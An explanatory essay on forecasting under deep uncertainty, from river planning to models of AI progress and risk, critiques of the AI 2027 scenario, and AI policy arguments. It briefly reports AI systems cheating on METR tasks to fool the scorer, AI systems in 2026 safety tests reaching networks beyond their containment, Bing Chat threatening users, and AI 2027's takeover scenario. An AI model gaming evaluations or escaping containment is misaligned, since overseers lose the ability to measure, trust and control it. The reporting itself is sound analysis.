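The Bureau reduced this danger by looking well beyond the historical record. In about a quarter of its flow series, the driest year is drier than any since 1906. The dry winter of 2025–26, which brought the lowest snowpack on record, therefore didn't take the river outside the range the Bureau had considered. But the futures in its draft differed only in the river's flow and the starting levels of the reservoirs. None included a court order that changes who must give up water, and Nevada is now seeking a ruling that could force the department to redo its plan.

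Analysts can ask opponents of a plan how it might fail, and can add futures that fit different groups' views of the world. This should catch dangers that somebody has thought of but the analysts have ignored. To guard against dangers nobody has thought of, planners need some protection that doesn't depend on foreseeing them, such as spare capacity or a decision they can reverse. The PRIM algorithm can't find these dangers, because it only sorts failures that analysts have already simulated.

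### Do these methods improve decisions?

Lempert argues that methods like RDM can repair "fractured conversations" between experts, officials and the public. The Colorado case gives this claim some support. The Bureau put a simplified version of its analysis online, and by November 2025, 791 people had registered and created 356 plans. The website helped shape the Maximum Flexibility and Enhanced Coordination plans, the two that protected Lake Powell best. Conservation groups praised the method in comments published by Audubon (2026), although conservation groups had also proposed the original version of the Maximum Flexibility plan.

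But the seven states still didn't agree. They mostly accepted that the river was carrying less water, but disagreed about who should use less. The upstream states said they already lived with smaller supplies in dry years, and the downstream states said everyone should share the cuts. Simulating more futures can't settle a dispute about fairness. The simulations may have made the discussion better informed, but nobody can observe how the talks would have gone without them.

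Experiments allow a fairer comparison, though on a much smaller scale. In a 2017 study by Min Gong and colleagues, people chose how to manage a fishery using either scenarios or a forecast. Those who saw scenarios chose robust plans more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. So the way analysts present uncertainty can change what people choose. The experiment could not determine whether the people who saw scenarios chose better, because that depends on how much weight the worst cases deserved.

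RDM's developers list fuller evaluation of its effects among the work still to do. Most published applications describe an analysis and the resulting plan, and the people who did the analysis often wrote the account. Few follow the plan for long enough to compare its results with those of a simpler method. The Thames plan has the longest record of the cases here. The agency brought a deadline forward by 15 years when it reviewed the evidence, but that was a change to a document. The harder test will come around 2040, when a government has to commit a very large sum to a barrier that London may not need for another 30 years.

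## How weak are the models of AI risk?

London's flood planners can measure the sea level every day and know roughly what a rise would do to the city. People who forecast the risks of advanced AI, by contrast, are trying to predict when companies will build systems that don't exist yet and what harm those systems might do. They rely on trend lines, simulations, panels of experts and direct estimates of harm.

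### Trend lines

Most forecasters start from a trend measured by METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to an AI system. The longer a task takes people, the less often the system tends to succeed. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the system's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time (or 80% of the time, on a stricter measure).

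In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizons of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Over 2024 and early 2025, they had doubled about every three and a half months, though this faster figure rests on only a few systems. Ten doublings would lengthen a time horizon from 15 minutes to about six weeks of full-time work, which would take nearly six years at the slower pace and less than three at the faster one.

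The faster pace has matched the data better so far, so anyone who extended the seven-month trend in 2025 underestimated progress. Nobody knows if the faster pace will last. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small forecasting group, suggested that progress sped up because companies began to spend much more in 2024 on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. They can't keep raising that spending so quickly once it makes up most of their training costs, so he thought a slowdown was more likely. He also thought it possible that the faster doublings were the start of a much greater acceleration.

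Kokotajlo also listed faults in the measurements. As he understood it, METR had timed more skilled people on the longer tasks, so an hour at one end of the scale isn't quite the same as an hour at the other. Because of the way METR fits its curve, a system that gets better at some tasks can get a shorter time horizon. He guessed that neither fault made a huge difference. He was more worried that long tasks cost so much to build and time that METR might give up measuring by 2027.

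Scoring created a different problem in June 2026, when METR's time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the system cheated. The gap is a factor of about 25, or more than four and a half doublings, which is about a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months. Either scoring rule is defensible. A system that can fool the scorer may be very capable, but an employer who wanted the task done would have got nothing useful.

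Even a perfect measurement would leave most of the question open. METR's tasks have clear scores, but predicting the automation of a company's research from success on them requires further assumptions, and predicting a catastrophe requires still more.

### The AI 2027 simulation

The best-known attempt to add those assumptions is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman in 2027. It has two endings, and in the worse one the AI systems kill everybody. Eli Lifland, one of its co-authors, explains in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within a few weeks.

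A note added to AI 2027 in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the authors' single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Many readers had taken 2027 for the central forecast. The median can fall after the most likely year because a forecaster who thinks the event might take decades will have a long tail of late dates.

The forecasters backed up the date with a simulation of when a company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that does the work of its best programmers about 30 times as fast and as cheaply. The simpler version extends METR's trend, starting from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters then had to guess what time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.

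A computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym read the code and published a long attack on it. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to an assumption that the forecasters gave a probability of roughly 40%, which is that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀ months and each later one is shorter by a share α, then n doublings take

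t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) ÷ α

Solving for n and doubling the starting time horizon H₀ that many times gives

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, so H grows without limit as the bracket shrinks towards zero. The table compares this curve, with α = 0.1, to one with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months.

| Months after the start | Time horizon if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time horizon if each doubling takes 10% less time |
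|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 42 | 160 hours | 14 million hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

The curve reaches infinity after T₀ ÷ α months, which is 45 here. The starting value doesn't appear in that formula, so the date would be the same even if AI systems could currently complete only tasks that take a nanosecond. A Reddit user tested the full simulation by lowering the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035.

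The curve also makes the forecasters' disagreement look smaller than it was. Lifland's threshold is about 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. With a constant doubling time, a system would take more than two years to get from one to the other, but on the accelerating curve it takes about eight months. The value of α has a much larger effect. Lowering it from 10% to 5% delays the point where the curve reaches infinity to 90 months, and raising it to 20% brings that point forward to 22.5 months. The original simulation let many inputs vary, but it fixed α at 10% in every run that used the curve.

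In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi defends the forecasters but agrees that α should have been treated as uncertain and that the nanosecond test exposed a real fault. He thinks the acceleration should start only once time horizons reach some number of minutes, as they had by 2025. The infinity bothers him less, because he thinks it doesn't matter if a model of runaway progress gives nonsense once it gets that far. That is a fair defence of the model's results at 45 months, but it doesn't justify the results for the months before, when the same feature of the curve already brings the dates forward.

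AI 2027 argues that the trend in AI systems' time horizons must eventually reach infinity. METR defines a task's length by how long people take over it, so a system that beat people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit to its time horizon. A trend with a constant doubling time never gets there. But the forecast's first write-up admitted a difficulty. METR counts how often a system succeeds, whether or not people would do better, and people too fail more often at longer tasks. On that definition, the time horizon of even a superhuman system could stay finite. titotal objected that an infinite time horizon, taken literally, would mean a task that a person could finish only with infinite time. The authors later said that they had the comparison with people in mind. Even if the trend must end in infinity, their argument doesn't fix the shape of the curve or the date.

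They also argued that a programmer who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two is harder. titotal doubted this was true of people, and doubted it more for AI systems, because they learn from examples and have far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones.

### Six curves through the same points

METR's data at the time covered 11 systems. titotal drew six curves and noted when each would reach the two thresholds. Someone could defend each curve as consistent with the data, given a plausible reason to ignore some of the points.

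| Assumption | Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) | Lifland's threshold (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, plus faster research thanks to AI | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The pace of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
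| Progress levels off at a time horizon of 10 hours | never | never |

He endorsed none of them and didn't think they were equally likely. The top row has since failed, because in August 2026 the AI 2027 team itself still treated the full automation of coding as a future event.

titotal also fitted two curves to all the data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past almost equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a time horizon of a few months. This is the same trouble as with the damage function in DICE, where a square and a fourth power agree about the warming so far and disagree violently about six degrees. The AI 2027 authors liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have been at home on their own blog.

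### What the authors conceded

titotal found outright mistakes as well. The simulation speeds up progress as AI systems begin to help with research. When he ran it backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI was between 3% and 30%. A graph that the authors had shared widely did not come from the simulation at all. In the more elaborate version, which the authors preferred, they described fitting a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the code used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland said that the fitted curve had informed those choices.

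AI Futures Project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* traces the model's poor fit to the past mainly to a bug, and fixing it pushed the arrival of the superhuman coder back by nine months. Fixing everything the two critics raised, along with a few smaller faults, moved the median arrival date in the simpler version from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs, and lowered the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

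They kept the accelerating curve and decided that it deserved more than the 45% weight Lifland had originally given it. They also pointed out that other forecasts in the field had contained errors just as large. One rival forecast estimated that running a transformative AI system would cost 100 million to 10 billion times as much as running GPT-4, which Kokotajlo thought far too high. This comparison is a reasonable defence of their work, but it doesn't make the forecasts more reliable for people who want to use them.

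### A forecast that keeps moving

The forecasts have been revised several times since, and their milestones differ. An "automated coder" is a system that a company would keep over its human programmers if it had to choose. A "superhuman AI researcher" could replace the human researchers too, so it is harder to build.

| Date of forecast | Whose forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Simpler simulation, Lifland's inputs | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
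| Later in 2025 | The same, corrected | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| December 2025 | New simulation, Lifland's inputs | Superhuman coder | about 2032 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

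The December 2025 simulation put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. Of the five-year difference, about two years came from assuming that AI systems would speed up research less before they could do all the coding, partly because discoveries get harder to find. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments need. Changes to other inputs added another year. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that improvements to the model had changed its authors' views more than any event in the world had. Most of the correction was for structural error.

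Many of the inputs are still guesses, as the authors acknowledge, and a single modeling choice can shift the forecast by years. With Kokotajlo's inputs, replacing the accelerating curve with a constant doubling time delays the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecast dates were moving closer again. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) then wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder needs or how fast the trend would accelerate. They added two methods, which extrapolate the growth in AI companies' revenue and in the speed-up programmers get from AI.

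A simple form of the speed-up method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19 times a programmer's unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. If AI now makes programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which he treated as a lower limit, it takes 44 months. If it makes them 4 times as fast, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, it takes 13 months.

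All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would count for more if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The same few forecasters chose them all, and they admit they may have leaned towards confirming what they already thought.

The largest jump came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They published in a hurry and warned of possible mistakes. METR would not have been surprised by a total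 anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, which by the same calculation would put the factor due to AI anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4.

Over 19 months, the forecast moved several years later and then most of the way back. If the November forecast is right, the careful revision of December 2025 fixed real errors but made the forecast less accurate. This can happen when a model has several errors that partly cancel out.

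Older models of this kind have also been wrong in both directions. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that computers would match people by 2010, and later changed the date to 2040. A simulation by Tom Davidson originally gave 2040, but computing power and the efficiency of AI software both grew faster than he had assumed. With newer data, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

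### How AI 2027 has done so far

AI Futures Project has also graded its own predictions, which few forecasters do. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In August 2026 the group put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it used and how it combined them. It had dropped some of the 2025 predictions from the second count, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

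The AI Futures Project thought the story's account of coding automation in early 2026 was very close. Chinese companies were about seven months behind American ones, and the story had said six. Revenue was higher than the story had predicted, as one of its writers noted in a discussion at Second Thoughts. But the Chinese government had not, as far as the group knew, merged the country's AI projects, and a survey measure of public concern about AI had barely changed. The group had also overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. It explains that METR had not yet published its finding that AI tools slowed some experienced programmers down.

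So far, events have moved more slowly than the story predicted on most things its authors can measure, but the gap is much smaller than many readers expected in 2025. These grades cover only the story's opening chapters. Nobody can yet grade the part in which AI systems improve each other and escape human control.

### Expert panels

Surveying many experts is an alternative to simulation, but their answers can be inconsistent. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for machines that could fully take over every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a 69-year gap is hard to justify. Many respondents had probably not thought much about either question.

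The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped found, has tried to do better by choosing its forecasters carefully and checking their answers. For a 2022 tournament, it recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on short-term political and economic questions. It encouraged them to argue with each other and revise their forecasts.

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters' good record on elections and oil prices evidently didn't carry over to AI. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The experts' median forecast was 2030, and they gave an 8.6% probability that it would happen by 2025. The superforecasters' median was 2035, and they gave a 2.3% probability. Systems from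 OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which looked at predictions for a single year, found that forecasters tended to expect too much progress. It also found that those who expected human-level AI before 2030 had predicted higher scores on a hard mathematics test. But two people who agree about next year's scores can still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, because one thinks the scores mean less. Checking short-term forecasts therefore tests only part of what a panel believes.

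### Estimates of harm

On the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 panel, the median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates barely changed. In the 2023 survey of academics, the median probability that advanced AI would lead to extinction or something as bad was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

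These numbers differ by a factor of more than 20, and nobody can say which is too high. The institute found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their fear of long-term catastrophe. So the superforecasters' poor record on AI progress is a reason to doubt their 0.38%, but it doesn't show that the experts' 3% is better, because someone can correctly predict how fast a technology will improve and still misjudge how dangerous it is.

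Estimates are easier to check when they concern one kind of harm and the steps that lead to it. In 2025 the institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI systems could match a team of top virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected this to happen only after 2030, but the institute then helped run the test and found that an existing system had already done it.

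The specialists had only guessed at how a test score translates into danger, and a model that scores high on written questions might be of little use to a beginner doing lab work. So we can't conclude that the risk had risen fivefold without anyone noticing.

A randomised trial published in 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that step directly. Researchers at Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a set of biology tasks. Half could use AI systems and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

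The people with AI did somewhat better on most of the tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, though that difference could be due to chance. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large benefit, but poor evidence against a moderate one. It tested systems from mid-2025, and later ones may help more. It also didn't cover people who already have training, who might be more dangerous to begin with.

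In biology, the specialists underestimated how soon AI systems would pass the test, but anyone who treated the test as a measure of what beginners can do in a laboratory would have overestimated the danger at that time. These errors skew estimates of the risk in opposite directions, and nobody knows their net effect.

### When containment fails

Many risk estimates also rest on the assumption that an AI system being tested will stay inside its test environment. This proved false more than once in 2026, when systems in safety tests reached external networks that the testers had not meant them to access. The assumption matters because a company that believes its test environment is sealed can try out dangerous abilities expecting little risk to anyone else.

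The formula for flawed safety arguments applies to AI. Suppose a company calculates that a test has a one in a million chance of harming outsiders if containment holds. If there is a 1% chance that containment fails, and a 1 in 100 chance of harm if it does, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that containment fails, so the company's calculation barely affects the total.

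The incidents show that the assumption about containment was too optimistic, but they don't establish how often containment fails. Estimating that would require counting all the tests in which nothing went wrong, and a network left open by mistake is weaker evidence than an escape from a well-built barrier. AI 2027 made a similar mistake in its story, where the leading company could protect itself against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by the middle of 2026. In August the AI Futures Project judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was yet secure against current AI agents.

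### AI compared with climate and epidemics

Models in other fields are wrong too, so it helps to compare what modellers have to work with.

| | Data | Theory | Speed of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Thermometer readings since the nineteenth century, and ice cores and sediments for earlier periods | Well-tested physics for warming, but very little for economic damage | Years to decades |
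| Epidemics | Many past outbreaks, though each new disease differs | A well-understood account of how infections spread, but a poor one of how people will respond | Days to weeks |
| AI abilities | Test scores for a few years' worth of systems | No agreed account of why scores rise as they do, or what they imply for real work | Months |
| Harm from AI | Incidents and a few experiments, but no catastrophe | Disputed at nearly every step | None yet for catastrophe |

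AI forecasters have an advantage over climate scientists because they soon find out if they are wrong about next year's systems. titotal published his critique of AI 2027 within three months of the story's release, and the forecasters had rebuilt their simulation by the end of the year. Climate modellers wait much longer for this kind of correction, but they can rely on physics tested in other settings. AI 2027 has no similar basis for deciding whether each doubling should take 10% less time than the last, 5% less, or the same time.

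Epidemic modellers are better off than people who model climate damage or AI risk. When Ferguson's team published Report 9, its inputs were poor, but the team knew that infections multiply from person to person, and within weeks hospital admissions would show how fast. Nobody has a mechanism that well understood, or data that arrive that quickly, for estimating the chance that a very capable AI system turns against the people who built it. Estimates of that chance are most like economists' guesses about the damage from six degrees of warming.

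## Should models this weak guide AI policy?

Nobody in this dispute claims the models of AI risk are good. People disagree about what a government, or a student choosing a career, should do when the best available estimates are close to guesses. Some would keep the estimates out of policy. Others think that people who ignore the estimates will rely on worse guesses of their own.

### Probabilities without a basis

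Two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), object to policies based on an estimated probability of human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that a forecaster can try to justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI.

- **Counting similar cases.** A car insurer can count past accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. Researchers have looked at extinct animals and the industrial revolution instead, which tell us nothing about whether a company could build a system far more capable than people, or lose control of it.
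- **Calculating from a theory.** Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact that nobody has ever observed, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI.
- **Trusting a forecaster's judgement.** Narayanan and Kapoor call these estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They add that officials turn the numbers back into feelings. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%.

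They argue that a good track record doesn't help much, because the usual scoring methods barely penalise people who exaggerate tiny risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under one common scoring rule, the two would need to make about 100 million forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of scoring higher.

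That enormous number depends on the set-up. If both forecasters predicted the same events, and all the events had true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand events would usually be enough to tell the forecasters apart. But nobody has a thousand past forecasts of rare events that resemble an AI catastrophe, so the conclusion still holds for AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts them, and that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Stopping companies from releasing AI systems for anyone to download would take away something many people value, and a panel's guess of 3% does little to explain why they should lose it.

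*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. The essay predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, and argues that if so, drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse. It admits that this isn't certain. But the prediction is also a model, based on a comparison with earlier technologies, and a government that rejected restrictions because it expected slow change would be relying on that model.

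titotal, the physicist who found the faults in the AI 2027 simulation, is more worried about how people use such forecasts. He doesn't mind people making "shoddy toy models", but he had seen some of them base life decisions on this one. He advises plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and warns against actions that could backfire badly if the forecast is wrong. He declined to offer a forecast of his own because he thought it would probably be shaky too.

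### Small probabilities and enormous stakes

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to giving a claim a small probability without much evidence, then multiplying that probability by stakes so large that the result outweighs everything else. This way of arguing can make almost any danger look urgent.

Suppose a person is 99% sure of a model in which preventing extinction is worth 1 unit. She gives the other 1% to a model in which it is worth a million units, because vast numbers of people might live in the future. The probability-weighted average is about 10,000 units, and nearly all of it comes from the model she thinks is false.

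Thorstad replies that anyone can invent claims with enormous stakes. For example, a future dictator might torture everyone for a very long time, which would make preventing extinction terrible. Nobody gives that story a 1% chance, and there are countless others like it. Most of them must have tiny probabilities because they can't all be true. If the million-unit model had a one in a trillion chance of being right, it would add only a millionth of a unit to the average. Thorstad therefore wants direct evidence for such a claim before anyone gives it a probability as high as 1%.

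Richard Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad was criticising, replied that Thorstad had misread him. Chappell had used 1% only to illustrate how averages work. He argued that critics can't dismiss the case for a vast future just by calling it inconclusive, because even an unlikely model can dominate the average. They would have to show that the model's probability is negligible. Chappell also denied that the sceptic's starting estimate is correct by default, since reasonable people disagree about what is implausible to begin with.

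Chappell's arithmetic is right, but Thorstad is also right that the probability has to come from somewhere else. Their dispute matters less for AI policy than it might seem, because there is a case for reducing the risk that doesn't depend on future generations.

### How much should a country spend?

The economist Charles Jones made that case with a simple model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), counting only people who are already alive. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than yearly US GDP per person of about $85,000.

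The money is worth spending only if it reduces the risk. Let s be the share of GDP that the country should spend. Jones's first, rough calculation is

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thought this was plausibly at least 0.01. He assumed a 1% risk and valued a life at 180 times a person's annual consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

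He then built a fuller model, in which AI might kill everyone at the end of a ten-year period. In his baseline case the risk is 1%, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $4.7 trillion a year in the United States.

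The fuller model gives a much higher answer mainly because it assumes that spending is more effective at lowering the risk. At the best level of spending, 1% more money lowers the risk by about 0.27%, compared with 0.01% in the rough calculation, but nobody has measured either figure.

The table changes one input at a time. The results for risks of 1% and 0.5% are Jones's own, and the others come from solving his equation.

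| Input | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline (1% risk) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 3% | 27% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.38% | 5% |
| Risk of 0.2% | nothing |
| A year's GDP would remove 90% of the removable risk | 10.5% |
| A year's GDP would remove 20% of it | 7% |
| A year's GDP would remove 10% of it | nothing |

(Spending falls when the money is very effective because the country needs less of it.)

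The figures of 3% and 0.38% are the median estimates of AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament. They cover the period to 2100, while Jones's model covers about a decade, and that difference could change the decision. With the other inputs at their baseline values, the break-even probability is about 0.24%. If only half of the superforecasters' 0.38% falls within the next decade, the probability is 0.19% and the country should spend nothing.

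Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. In his slides from August 2025, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them and zero in 33%. The average rose to 20.7% when he let the risk range up to 10% instead of 2%, and to 18.4% when he kept the lower range but gave some weight to a future generation as large as the present one.

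These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose. He assumed that spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0% and 99% of the removable risk, with every value equally likely, and he had no data to support that. Pindyck's complaint about climate models applies here too, because assigning probabilities to unknown inputs doesn't make them known. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

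The calculation is still useful. The public argument is mostly about the probability of catastrophe, but Jones's answer depends just as much on whether spending would reduce it. A government that took the model seriously might begin by paying for research into which safety measures work, even if it didn't believe the 15.8% figure.

### Inaction is also a bet

People who defend weak forecasts point out that many decisions can't wait for better forecasts. Zvi says a model like AI 2027 should be judged by whether it is a better basis for a decision than a made-up number or no forecast at all. A forum essay written in reply to titotal agrees and adds that there may be no plan that works under every forecast.

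The essay gives examples from careers in AI policy. Someone who expects human-level AI within a few years might try to influence the current administration immediately. Someone who expects it in 30 years might do better to spend a long time building expertise. A person who tries to prepare for both may do badly either way. Suppose the plans have these values:

| Plan | If AI advances quickly | If AI advances slowly |
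|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 2 |
| Build expertise | 1 | 8 |
| Do some of each | 5 | 4 |

Doing some of each has the best worst case and the smallest maximum regret, but it is never the best plan on average. Acting now is best on average if the chance of fast progress is above 40%, and building expertise is best if it is lower. Even a rough forecast is valuable here, because a plan that ignores forecasts does worse on average. Eli Lifland, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, said in the comments on titotal's critique that it was hard to follow advice to be robust without at least a vague idea of how likely the various possibilities were.

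But knowing that inaction is a bet doesn't help a government choose an action, because it supports subsidising AI as much as banning it. To choose between measures, a government needs to know how much each would change the risk, which it can't learn from a single probability of catastrophe. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that astronomers can estimate how likely an asteroid impact is if nobody intervenes. The risk from AI without safety work is much harder to estimate, because companies have to make their systems somewhat controllable to sell them.

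Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar problem when they say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Another reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that a policy would raise it.

### Mistakes that are hard to undo

A government's choice of bet would matter less if the government could always reverse it. The forum essay defends people who reacted to forecasts of short AI timelines by saving less or postponing children for a few years, arguing that neither does irreversible damage if the forecasts are wrong. That is too optimistic about postponing children, since some people who wait will no longer be able to have them.

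Governments face the same difficulty. If they wait too long, a company may release a dangerous AI system for anyone to download, and nobody can recall all the copies. If they act too early, they may create a licensing system that protects the largest companies from competition, and those companies will lobby to keep it. A war between the United States and China would be at least as hard to undo as a bad law, and one commenter on titotal's critique feared that forecasts like AI 2027 would make such a war more likely by helping to justify hostility between the two countries.

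Delay can also lead to deaths. In earlier work that he summarises in his slides, Jones asked what risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. Under one common assumption about the value of extra income, they should accept a risk of 33%. If extra income loses its value faster as people get richer, they should accept 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, even these more cautious people should accept about 25%, because they would otherwise be likely to die of something else.

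So for each measure, officials have to ask how easily they could repeal it and what would happen in the meantime if they didn't adopt it.

### When is a bad model worse than none?

Lifland called his team's forecast the "least bad" model of when advanced AI would arrive, according to Zvi, who agreed. Lifland argued that publishing such a model shows readers where its conclusions come from and lets other people correct it, which did happen after titotal published his critique.

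The economist Tyler Cowen took the same episode as proof that predictions of AI doom need traditional peer review. Zvi called this absurd, since a detailed public critique was already a review by peers. But one of Zvi's readers pointed out that journals review papers before publishing them, while most of the people who will ever read AI 2027 saw it before anyone had corrected it. Publishing the forecast led to improvements, but these did little for readers who had already acted on it.

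The least bad model is also not always worth using. Zvi accepts that a model must reach some minimum quality, though he thinks AI 2027 does. A commenter on titotal's critique gave two examples of models he considered worse than none. One was the economist Paul Samuelson's prediction that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. The other was *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 economics paper that politicians cited to justify spending cuts in Europe. Its spreadsheet mistakenly left several countries out of an average.

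It is hard to prove that these models made decisions worse, because politicians who already wanted to cut spending could have found another justification. But the examples show how a model can do harm by making a guess look like a finding, so that people stop considering the alternatives.

How good a model needs to be also depends on what it is for. AI 2027 was good enough to show that people shouldn't dismiss the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research within a few years. It wasn't good enough to support a plan that would work only if this happened in 2027, since its authors later moved their own estimates by several years. Gregory Lewis, another commenter, suggested that anyone using such models should draw on many different ones, including some in which progress stalls, and give AI 2027 very little weight. That would be similar to testing a plan in many possible futures,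 and people would be less likely to treat one guess as a finding.

### Rules that produce evidence

In the arguments so far, the quality of the evidence is taken as given. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments can improve it, and that demanding strong evidence before passing any rules can prevent that evidence from being produced.

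Companies know things about their AI systems that nobody else does, and often have reasons to keep quiet. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the documents in court.

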